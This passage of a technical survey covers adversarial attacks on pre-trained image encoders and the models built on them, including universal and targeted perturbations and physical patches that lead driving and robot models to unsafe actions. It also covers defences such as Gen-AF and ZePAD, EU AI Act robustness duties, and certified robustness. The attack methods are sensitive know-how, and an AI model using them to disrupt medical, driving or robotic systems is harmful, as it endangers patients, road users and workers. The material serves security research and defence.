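An attacker who has both the encoder and the recipe could ignore the recipe and run the embedding attack, so knowing the recipe can't make the best available attack worse. The result shows that the recipe added little when the attacker used it to build this kind of proxy. A proper test would apply the same recipe to a different encoder, compare the resulting proxies with the embedding attack, and use more than one target encoder.

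### One perturbation for many images

In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which uses a public encoder to make universal perturbations. The attacker needs only the encoder and an unrelated set of images, and doesn't know the pre-training data or the downstream task. AdvEncoder makes either a faint pattern over the whole image, with a perturbation budget of 10/255, or a visible patch that covers 3% of the image.

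The targets were small ResNet-18 encoders from 14 pre-training methods, with downstream tasks that included traffic signs. On average, the faint pattern succeeded 79% of the time against encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and 74% against those pre-trained on ImageNet. The patch averaged about 91% over both groups. Zhou and colleagues describe the goal as changing the model's answer, so these rates may not be directly comparable with transfer success rates.

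AdvEncoder also weakened image retrieval, where a system searches a collection for pictures like one the user supplies. With one encoder, the faint pattern lowered a retrieval score for traffic signs from 93.9 to 42.8, and the patch lowered it to 11.6.

The attacker's choice of images sometimes had a large effect on the success rate. For a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to STL-10, the success rate was 30% when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images and 59% with ImageNet images. STL-10's images come from ImageNet, so the ImageNet images resembled the downstream data more closely.

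### Five kinds of task

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) extended encoder-only attacks to larger transformers and more tasks. A transformer's *attention* weights control how much each part of an image influences the features of the other parts. The attack changes both these weights and the final features, without using labels or text.

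The table compares it with attacks that use the downstream task. For segmentation and depth estimation, these are the task attacks of Kowalczuk and colleagues.

| Task and measure | Budget | No attack | Encoder-only attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, share of images fooled | 2/255 | – | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Retrieval, correct caption not ranked first | 2/255 | – | 99.8% | – |
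| Captioning, similarity to human captions | 8/255 | 1.29 | 0.07 | – |
| Segmentation, overlap score | 8/255 | 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Depth estimation, error | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 2.60 |

The encoder-only attack was nearly as damaging as the task attack in classification and slightly more damaging in segmentation, where both attacks left scores close to zero. In depth estimation, it added about half as much error as the task attack. Attacking only attention worked better than attacking only the features for captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are in the picture, but attacking the features worked better for classification and retrieval.

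Silva and colleagues argue that one perturbed image could disrupt every application built on the same encoder. Their results make this plausible, but they used different encoders, images and perturbation budgets across the five tasks, so they did not show that a single image can disrupt all of them.

### Choosing the wrong answer

These attacks make a model give some wrong answer, without controlling which one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, set a harder goal, which is to make the model give the same answer as it gives for another image of the attacker's choice. Their attack tries to match the two images' features. If g is the encoder, F is any head and x_t is the chosen image, then

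g(x + δ) = g(x_t) implies F( g(x + δ) ) = F( g(x_t) )

The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the head or the names of the classes. In practice the features match only approximately, so some heads may still classify the two images differently.

Lei and colleagues measured how often attacked images received the label the attacker intended. With ten classes, this would happen about 10% of the time without any attack. They tested ten small encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, using three datasets for the attacker and the same three for the downstream task. Averaged over the encoders, the success rate ranged from 60.8% to 100% across the nine combinations. In the hardest combination, it ranged from 21% to 98% for individual encoders. With a larger encoder from CLIP, it was between 68% and 100%.

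Unlike AdvEncoder, the method makes a different perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues used the same perturbation for every image, the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from almost 100% to 35%.

The paper doesn't give a numerical perturbation budget. It shows examples that look similar to the originals, and reports that a stronger setting made the changes noticeable. Without a budget, readers can't tell whether the attack would work at 4/255 or 8/255, or compare its success rates fairly with those of the other attacks.

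### Attacks after full fine-tuning

If the downstream team trains the whole model, its encoder will differ from the one the attacker downloaded. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* found that full fine-tuning greatly weakened proxy attacks, but reports that the embedding attack remained effective. Zhou and colleagues found that AdvEncoder still worked after they fully fine-tuned one type of encoder on four datasets. But they describe this defence as using little data, so the encoder may not have changed much.

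Lei and colleagues fully fine-tuned six of the ten encoders on STL-10, and the attack's average success was 84% for one and above 99% for the other five. However, the other four encoders had the lowest average attack success on STL-10 when frozen, so these results probably overstate how well the attack would survive fine-tuning across all ten.

Lei and colleagues suggest that the attack survives because fine-tuning barely changes the encoder. They don't report how much the weights or features changed, but the explanation is reasonable here, since STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with the pre-training data. A hospital that fine-tunes on X-rays may need to change the encoder much more. These experiments show that full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence, but they don't show how much it would protect the hospital.

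### Sharing weights or sharing data

A team could also choose a different encoder from the one the attacker is likely to download. When Silva and colleagues attacked a CLIP transformer with photographs from Flickr, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time, meaning that the model failed to rank a correct caption first. The same kind of attack succeeded only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time on two other image-text models, and 6.4% on a convolutional version of CLIP. The convolutional version had the same developers and general training method as the transformer, but that was not enough for the attack to transfer well.

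Lei and colleagues found much stronger transfer between encoders. They built attacks on four encoders and tested them on others pre-trained with different methods. Excluding tests on the encoder used to build the attack, average success ranged from 56% to 81%, depending on the source encoder. But all these encoders had the same ResNet-18 architecture and pre-training dataset, and success still fell to 3.6% for one pair.

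These results suggest that a different encoder helps most when its architecture and training data also differ. This fits the earlier finding that attacks transferred more readily between deepfake detectors with shared pre-training. The evidence is still limited because the two papers used different tasks and one doesn't report an attack budget.

### Gen-AF

Two defences specifically target attackers who have the public encoder. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), some of whom also developed AdvEncoder, present the first, Gen-AF, in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. The paper considers attackers who have both the encoder and its pre-training data, only the encoder, or neither.

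Gen-AF first tested four common defences on traffic signs. Blurring, compressing or otherwise altering the images left AdvEncoder's success rate above 40%, even at the strongest settings. Removing weights from the network helped only slightly until at least 60% of them were gone, which lowered clean accuracy by nearly 30%. Average attack success stayed above 50% after training a new network to imitate the original, and also after adversarial training of the head alone. Adversarial training of the whole model gave some robustness but noticeably lowered clean accuracy.

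Gen-AF has two stages. The first trains the whole model on adversarial examples, with a low learning rate for the encoder and a normal one for the head. It also adds a penalty that preserves the similarities between images:

L = Σ [ w log( w / w′ ) + (1 − w) log( (1 − w) / (1 − w′) ) ]

For each pair of images, w is their similarity as a share of the first image's total similarity to all the others, and w′ is the same share after the attack. A pair adds nothing to the penalty if its share doesn't change, and adds 0.14 if the attack lowers the share from 0.5 to 0.25.

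The second stage estimates how much each layer contributes to robustness by slightly changing its weights and measuring the effect on the adversarial loss. It then freezes the layers that contribute most and trains the others on clean images to recover accuracy.

With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, Gen-AF models averaged 65% to 87% accuracy across six downstream datasets under the AdvEncoder attack. The comparison with ordinary training is harder to judge. On animal photographs, one ordinary model had 65% clean accuracy, while the Gen-AF model from the same encoder scored 90% to 92% under four attacks. A defence alone is unlikely to explain this gap, so the ordinary model may have received much less training.

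*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* is less favourable to Gen-AF, reporting that it raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

### ZePAD

That paper introduces the second defence, ZePAD, whose designers also worked on the targeted attack. ZePAD's threat model covers untargeted attacks made from public encoders. The defender can change the architecture and wants to protect several downstream tasks with one round of adversarial fine-tuning.

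ZePAD combines three encoders. The team takes two public encoders with different pre-training methods and fine-tunes them on adversarial examples, using the same similarity penalty as Gen-AF. It trains the third on its own clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and the final answer depends on how confident each one is. The locally trained encoder should be more confident on clean images, and the other two on attacked ones. The team can also use a mismatch in confidence to detect an attack.

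With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average clean accuracy from 79.2% to 94.5% on traffic signs and from 66.4% to 94.6% on photographs of house numbers. On STL-10, average accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.5%. Much of the improvement probably comes from the locally trained encoder. On house numbers, accuracy with a single public encoder ranged from 58% to 73%, while ZePAD scored 94% to 95% whichever public encoder it started from. A hospital with few images might not be able to train a local encoder this good.

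ZePAD improved robustness by up to 73.86% according to its abstract, or 73.05% according to its introduction. Both are best-case figures, so they give little indication of the typical benefit.

The robustness figures given here for Gen-AF were measured against attackers who don't know about the defence. None of the three attackers in its threat model has access to the finished model, and ZePAD's threat model also assumes attackers who work from public encoders. These results can't show how robust either defence is to an attacker who knows how it works. Testing that requires an adaptive attack on the complete defended system, including ZePAD's rule for combining answers.

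This test is particularly useful for Gen-AF because its published algorithm makes the adversarial training images once, before training starts, whereas standard adversarial training makes new ones as the weights change. The finished model may therefore have weaknesses that the original training images don't expose.

### A lower bound on the risk

An attacker with full knowledge can use any attack that needs only the encoder, so for a given model and budget, the damage in these simulations is a lower bound on the damage the strongest attacker could do.

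The hardened DINO encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested was far weaker against task attacks than against embedding attacks. An attacker who guesses the task may therefore be able to do more damage to such an encoder by training a linear head similar to the victim's and attacking that proxy instead of the embedding.

The simulations also show that products with the same encoder can share errors, which matters if a hospital uses a second model to check the first. Suppose an attack fools each model on 60% of X-rays. If their errors were independent, it would fool both on 36%, but if they failed on the same images, it would fool both on 60%. The studies show that one attack method can work on many models, but they mostly report success for one model at a time, not how often two models fail on the same image.

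The experiments also don't measure how often anyone attempts such an attack. In the simulations, the researchers could change the pixels of every test image directly. A real attacker would need a way to alter the X-ray file or the camera's picture before it reached the model, and a 99% success rate in the laboratory doesn't indicate how often that happens.

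## Tests in medicine, driving and robotics

To attack a working system, someone has to change its model's input. A *digital* attack alters the image data after a scanner or camera has recorded it, which requires access to the stored file or the camera feed. A *physical* attack alters something in the scene, such as a road sign, so it doesn't require breaking into a computer.

Physical attacks have to work under changing conditions. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that pixel noise computed for one image fails on pictures taken from other angles or in other light. Physical attackers therefore often use a *patch*, a printed pattern that can have any colours but covers only part of the scene. They choose the patch p that does the most damage on average over many random changes t in position, size or lighting:

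max_p E_t( L( f( t(x, p) ), y ) )

The limit on a patch is its area, so its results aren't comparable with those at a budget such as 8/255.

### Medicine

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested vision-language models that answer questions about eight kinds of medical image, including X-rays, CT scans and close-up pictures of skin. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did well on clean images, but PGD attacks lowered their accuracy to about 25%, which is no better than guessing if most questions offered four possible answers. Adversarially fine-tuned models kept much higher accuracy.

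Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, used adapters to fit pre-trained models to the task of outlining organs or diseased areas. They attacked the models with PGD and the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacks significantly lowered two measures of overlap, the Dice score and intersection over union. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels, 50 of them correctly, the Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas, or 0.5. Intersection over union is the shared area divided by the total area covered, or 0.33.

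Budathoki and Dhakal also looked for a universal perturbation for medical images but didn't find one. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), earlier researchers had found such perturbations for chest X-rays, and models remained somewhat vulnerable even after adversarial training.

An attacker may not need access to the finished medical model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests an attack built from an image encoder on large vision-language models. In one case study, the model had to classify 100 chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity, and the paper shows examples of wrong diagnoses. With only 25 images per class, the case study is better evidence that such errors can happen than of how often they would.

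Digital attacks on X-rays are more plausible than physical ones, because hospitals store and send X-rays as files. The attacker would need permission to change those files or a way into the hospital's network. Someone with that access could also swap two patients' images, but a small perturbation has the advantage that a radiologist might not notice it. The attack may not change the diagnosis, however, if the radiologist also reads the image independently of the model. Physical attacks are harder to imagine for X-rays than for photographs of skin, where a pen mark could appear in the picture.

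### Driving

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested adversarial patches on posters beside simulated roads. One target was Dolphins, a vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder and recommends driving actions in words. Its developers adapted it with instructions and answers about driving.

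The attack used only the model's answers. In each of 150 rounds, Fernandez and colleagues tried 40 random variations of the patch and adjusted the patch to resemble those that produced answers closest in meaning to an unsafe target sentence. In a city scene, the patch was a one-square-metre poster on a bus shelter, and the target answer was to accelerate while a pedestrian was crossing. In a motorway scene, the patch was a two-square-metre billboard, and the target answer was to turn right, towards a concrete barrier.

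Under attack, Dolphins recommended the unsafe action in 73% of the city frames and 79% of the motorway frames. The rate over both scenes was 76%, compared with 3.8% without the attack. Across the models in the study, the unsafe answers lasted an average of six to eight frames in a row, or three to four seconds with frames half a second apart. At the city scene's speed of 30 km/h, a car travels at least 25 metres in that time.

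The attack used the complete model, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness came from CLIP. The other two driving models gave unsafe answers in 74% and 75% of frames, so the problem isn't specific to Dolphins.

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked the features of Dolphins directly. They designed a camouflage pattern for the whole surface of a simulated car, to change the output of the encoder and of the layer that connects it to the language model. The attack succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of tests on predicting what would happen next, and 28% of perception tests, while a random pattern succeeded in none.

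An embedding attack did much worse in *Off the Rails* by Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026). They tested four planners that use camera images to score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one. All the attacks changed only the front camera's image, with a budget of 8/255. The task attack pushed the planner towards driving straight ahead too fast, drifting sideways or braking suddenly. The table gives the share of scenes in which the simulated car caused a collision.

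| Planner | No attack | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

A safety test based only on the embedding attack would have missed almost all the danger to DiffusionDrive. The embedding attack may not have been at full strength, because it needs a random starting point and its description doesn't mention one. Kong and colleagues also had more freedom, since they could use any colours over a whole car.

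The four planners had these collision rates without a separate safety rule to check the chosen path. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding one. A car with independent emergency braking might avoid some of the collisions.

Bouzidi and colleagues also pasted a patch onto pictures of a nearby vehicle, covering half the vehicle's width and half its height. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for a random pattern. GTRS-Dense's rose only from 0.7% to 2.9%. They tested each patch on the same driving scenes they used to optimise it, so it might work less well on a new road.

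A few tests used real objects. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone inside a moving car filmed a person with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. The detector found the person reliably when the paper was blank but missed them completely when the patch was printed on it. The blank sheet is a useful control because it shows that the paper alone didn't hide the person. The researchers say they couldn't strictly control all the conditions.

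In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two paper bars over about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary networks, each tested at four distances, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Networks that had also learned from a vision-language model were correct in 12 of 16. The sample is tiny, and every photograph was taken from less than five metres away, whereas a moving car needs to read signs from much further away. The researchers had also designed the bars for other models, so an attack aimed at the improved networks could cause more errors.

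Physical attacks are a more plausible threat on the road than changes to the camera feed. Anyone can put a sticker on a sign or rent an advertising space, while changing the feed requires access to the car's electronics. An attacker with that access might be able to interfere with the car more directly.

### Robotics

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Several of these models share encoders. For example, OpenVLA contains SigLIP and DINOv2, and π0 contains SigLIP as part of PaliGemma.

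Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, made patches using only the encoder weights from these robot models. The attack changes the image features as much as possible and disrupts their match with the instruction's features. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or about 5% of its area.

They tested the models in simulation on four groups of ten tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four groups. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that adds a second camera on the robot's wrist.

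| Model | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA, hardened encoder | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

OpenVLA failed every task with the adversarial patch. Two earlier attacks that used the complete model made it fail 97% of the time, so an attacker with only the encoder weights could do about as much damage. However, those weights came from the finished robot models. An attacker with only the original DINOv2 and SigLIP might do less damage if training the robot model changed the encoders' weights.

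Xu and colleagues hardened OpenVLA's encoder in much the same way as FARE, but with patched images, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This lowered the failure rate under their own attack to 65.8%, but 78% of attempts still failed under one attack on the complete model. As with the hardened DINO encoder, training against changes in the features gave less protection against a task attack.

The shared encoder can't explain all the differences between the models. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on three robot models, also found OpenVLA the most vulnerable and a version of π0 the most robust. An attack designed to stop the robot moving succeeded 95% of the time on OpenVLA and 60% on the π0 version. *AttackVLA* links the difference to how the models represent movements. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that training with several camera views made π0's encoder more robust. No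 controlled test has changed either factor on its own.

The patches of Xu and colleagues stayed in a fixed place in the image, like a sticker on the lens. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used a patterned, 3D-printed ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They designed the pattern in simulation without access to gradients. At each step, they chose a random change to all its colour values, ran the robot's task with that change and with its opposite, and moved the pattern towards whichever disrupted the task more.

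They then put the ball near a real two-armed robot and tested five tasks. The average success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4% with π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% with RDT, another robot model. This is strong evidence that a physical object can disrupt these robots, but they don't report how many times the robot attempted each task. They also don't report a test with a plain ball, and an unfamiliar object alone could account for some of the drop. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 21 points.

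A physical attack is plausible wherever strangers can leave objects near a robot, such as in a shop or a warehouse that handles other people's parcels. It's less likely in a closed factory, where someone who can place an object on the workbench could also damage the robot directly.

### Attackers or accidents

Some people argue that safety teams should worry less about attackers than about ordinary changes in the input. Scanners and patients differ between hospitals, but few hospitals will ever face an attacker who computes adversarial X-rays. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, describe differences between institutions, scanners and patient groups as a serious limit on even the best models. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, report critical weaknesses in vision-language models on what they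 call natural adversarial images, which require no attacker.

In simulation, the robot model π0 succeeded 75.1% of the time at a tidy table. Yang and colleagues' adversarial ball reduced its success rate to 36.4%. Random lighting, different materials and a few irrelevant objects reduced it about as much, to 35.4%, without any attack.

Defences can also lower accuracy on clean images. Suppose an ordinary X-ray model is right on 90% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones, while a hardened model is right on 85% and 50%. The hardened model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than one image in 11. By this measure, the ordinary model would be the better choice in most hospitals.

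The calculation counts all mistakes as equally harmful, but they may not be, because an attacker can choose which patient to target or when to attack. A poster that fools one car may also fool others with the same model. In such cases, a low average error rate does little to show that a system is safe.

Worst-case tests can also find failures that random tests miss. A random pattern on a nearby vehicle raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate by less than one point, while the optimised pattern raised it by 12 points. Clutter and the ball together reduced π0's success rate to 1.9%, so a robot that sometimes copes with each problem alone may almost always fail when both occur.

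Training against attacks sometimes also makes a model more robust to accidental disturbances. Hardening OpenVLA's encoder lowered its failure rate with random patches from 46.7% to 27.2%, almost the same as without a patch. But robustness to accidental disturbances doesn't always protect against attacks, as the DINOv2 results show. A small adversarial budget also can't cover the changes caused by a new scanner, which may alter the whole image by much more than 8/255.

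Teams therefore need both kinds of test, though which to run first depends on the field. A hospital has good reason to start by testing on images from other scanners and sites. A developer of driving systems has more reason to test against deliberate attacks early, because cars operate in public places where anyone can change the scene.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both problems for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against people who try to exploit a system's weaknesses. It names adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

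Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. It does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a company has to justify its own choice of tests.

The duty falls on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that sells an X-ray product built on DINOv3 has to show that the finished product meets the requirements, even though Meta trained the encoder. Article 15 mentions pre-trained components only in connection with poisoning, but the provider still has to deal with adversarial examples that exploit weaknesses in an encoder nobody has tampered with.

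Article 25 requires the supplier of a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access needed to comply. This does not apply to components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that downloads an open encoder may therefore have no right to ask its developer for robustness tests or details of the training data.

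The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including many medical devices. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle-approval rules, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

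For the X-ray company, a robustness score published with the encoder would be weak evidence of compliance, because fine-tuning on clean images can remove nearly all of an encoder's robustness. The company has all the product's weights, so it can run task attacks on the complete system. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, so the company has good reason to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or switches to a new version of the encoder.

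## Why guarantees are harder to give after transfer

An image that survives every attack a team tries may still be vulnerable to another one. A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation of a particular image smaller than a stated size, the *certified radius*, can change the model's answer. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a given size.

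A certificate can prove robustness for far fewer images than an attack fails on. Xia and colleagues asked whether an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could rotate the features of a protected CLIP encoder by more than 60 degrees. Their certificate ruled this out for 37.2% of images, while a strong version of PGD failed on every image, so the true share of resistant images is between 37.2% and 100%.

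Exact methods don't scale to large networks, so practical certification methods are conservative. They either prove that an image is safe from attack or give no result, and they may give no result even for images that are safe.

### How randomized smoothing works

The main way to certify large networks is *randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put into its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The network classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The certificate applies to this voting system, called the *smoothed classifier*, not to the network on its own.

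Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the winning answer, A, on a noisy copy, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, B. The certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. It assumes nothing about the network except the two probabilities, so it has to allow for the worst network that fits them. Cohen and colleagues show that this network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the shift carries the cloud straight towards it. The centre of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations inside the region for A, and the shift brings it ‖δ‖₂/σ closer to the edge.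 The probability of A is then still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

By the same reasoning, the probability of B is at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ). A stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ

and solving this for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the probability of A from 90% to 61% and raise that of B from 10% to 39%, so A would still win, but at length 0.64 the two could tie.

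The team can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies and uses cautious limits. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, often 0.1%.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a model that had 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified correct answers for 12% of images with their best model.

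### What the radius means for a full-size image

Most of the attacks in earlier sections were bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all d numbers in an image by ε produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.64/388, about 0.4/255, or less than half a brightness level. On a CIFAR-10 image, where √d is 55, the same radius covers 2.9/255. Covering 8/255 on the larger image would take a radius of 12.2.

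Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some network with the same p_A and p_B would change its answer, so no proof that uses only these two probabilities can guarantee robustness beyond R.

Taking more samples doesn't help much either. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same answer, the radius at σ = 0.5 would be about 1.9, which is 1.25/255 on the larger image. Stronger noise can increase the radius, but it also obscures the picture. Larger images can tolerate more noise because the noise averages out over neighbouring pixels, but only if the network has learned to process such images.

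Sampling is also slow because the network has to run once for every noisy copy of the input. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. The loss depends on the starting point. In *REaaS*, Qu, Jia and Gong (2023) measured an average certified radius on CIFAR-10 of 0.157 with 100,000 samples, 0.132 with 1,000 (16% smaller) and 0.091 with 100 (42% smaller).

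### What transfer adds

These limits also apply to a model certified on the task it was trained for. Transfer worsens some of the other difficulties and creates several new ones.

| Difficulty | Model on its original task | Model after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radii cover little in the ℓ∞ norm | present | present |
| Bounds on whole networks are loose | present, but the developer can design the network to tighten them | worse, because the team has to take the encoder as it is |
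| Smoothing needs a network that can read noisy images | the developer can train on noise | most public encoders learned from clean images |
| The proof needs an answer to protect | the classes are known | the classes are unknown when the developer releases the encoder |
| A proof holds only for particular weights | the developer certifies the finished model | fine-tuning changes the weights afterwards |
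| The radius depends on the margin | test images resemble the training images | new images and classes change the margins |
| Segmentation and depth need their own guarantees | present | present, and one encoder may serve several kinds of task |

### Certifying features before there is a task

A developer who doesn't know the task can still certify how far the features move. Xia and colleagues do this by averaging an encoder's features over many noisy copies of the image. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. Under a perturbation of length ε, the cosine similarity between the averaged features and the clean ones is at least

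2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

as long as this is positive. The argument is the same as for the vote, with S in place of the probability of A. If c is 0.8 and σ is 0.5, then S is 0.9, and the similarity stays above 0.5 for every perturbation shorter than 0.30.

Whether a similarity of 0.5 is enough depends on the task. Suppose the head compares the image vector with one vector per class, as CLIP does. Let a and b be the image's similarities to the correct vector and a rival, and let D be the distance between those two vectors. The answer cannot change while the similarity to the clean features stays above

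√( 1 − ((a − b)/D)² )

The ratio (a − b)/D is the distance to the decision boundary, as in the margin theorem of Nern and colleagues.

Suppose two class vectors are at right angles, so the distance D between them is 1.41, and an image has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to them. The similarity between the image's original and perturbed embeddings then has to stay above 0.91. If the classes are instead two captions with nearly the same meaning, D might be 0.63 and the image's similarities to them 0.30 and 0.28, which raises the requirement to 0.9995. With σ = 0.5 and S = 0.98, the encoder is equally stable in both cases, but the first image gets a certified radius of 0.19 and the second gets no certificate.

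With a protected CLIP encoder and σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 72.6% of images from 50 ImageNet classes, but for only 3.6% of COCO photographs when the task was to find the right caption. Clean accuracy differed less, at 95.9% on ImageNet and 56.1% on COCO. Many COCO captions describe similar scenes, so the closest wrong caption is often almost as good a match as the right one.

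A developer could not have promised even the 72.6% in advance. With 50 evenly spread class vectors, the formula requires a similarity above 0.70, but only 37.2% of images had a certified similarity of even 0.5 at that radius. The classification certificate seems to come from smoothing the output of a trained head instead of the encoder's features, in which case each new task needs a new certificate.

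Xia and colleagues also report that classification accuracy stayed near 86% under attacks with ℓ2 budgets up to 16. These attacks targeted the embedding, so an attack that targets the task might do far more damage.

A further test added smoothing with only eight noisy copies to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Under an attack with a budget of 16/255, the model's classification accuracy rose from 3.8% to 87.2%, compared with 24.8% with a FARE encoder. This is encouraging evidence about one attack but not a guarantee, because a perturbation of that size on a 224 by 224 image can have an ℓ2 norm of 24, far outside any radius the paper certifies.

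### Combining a head's margin with a bound on the encoder

Another approach is to prove a limit on the encoder once and let every downstream team combine it with its own margins. If an encoder has a Lipschitz constant L, then

‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂

Suppose the hospital finds that the features of an X-ray can move by any distance less than 1.5 without changing the diagnosis, and the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 10. Then no perturbation of the X-ray shorter than 1.5/10 = 0.15 can change the diagnosis. On a 224 by 224 colour image, this guarantee allows every pixel value to change by only about 0.1/255, but the proof doesn't require adding noise to the image or taking a vote over many predictions.

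A useful value of L is hard to find. The simplest method is to multiply the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the bound on the whole encoder is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the hospital's radius shrinks to 0.0015.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far above the network's true constant because it assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation in its own worst direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged and the true constant is 1. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for common networks, so no known method can do it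 efficiently in general.

A bound that only has to hold near one image can be much smaller. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, prove that if L_γ is the constant within a distance γ of the image and m is the feature margin, the certified radius is at least

max over γ of min( m/L_γ , γ )

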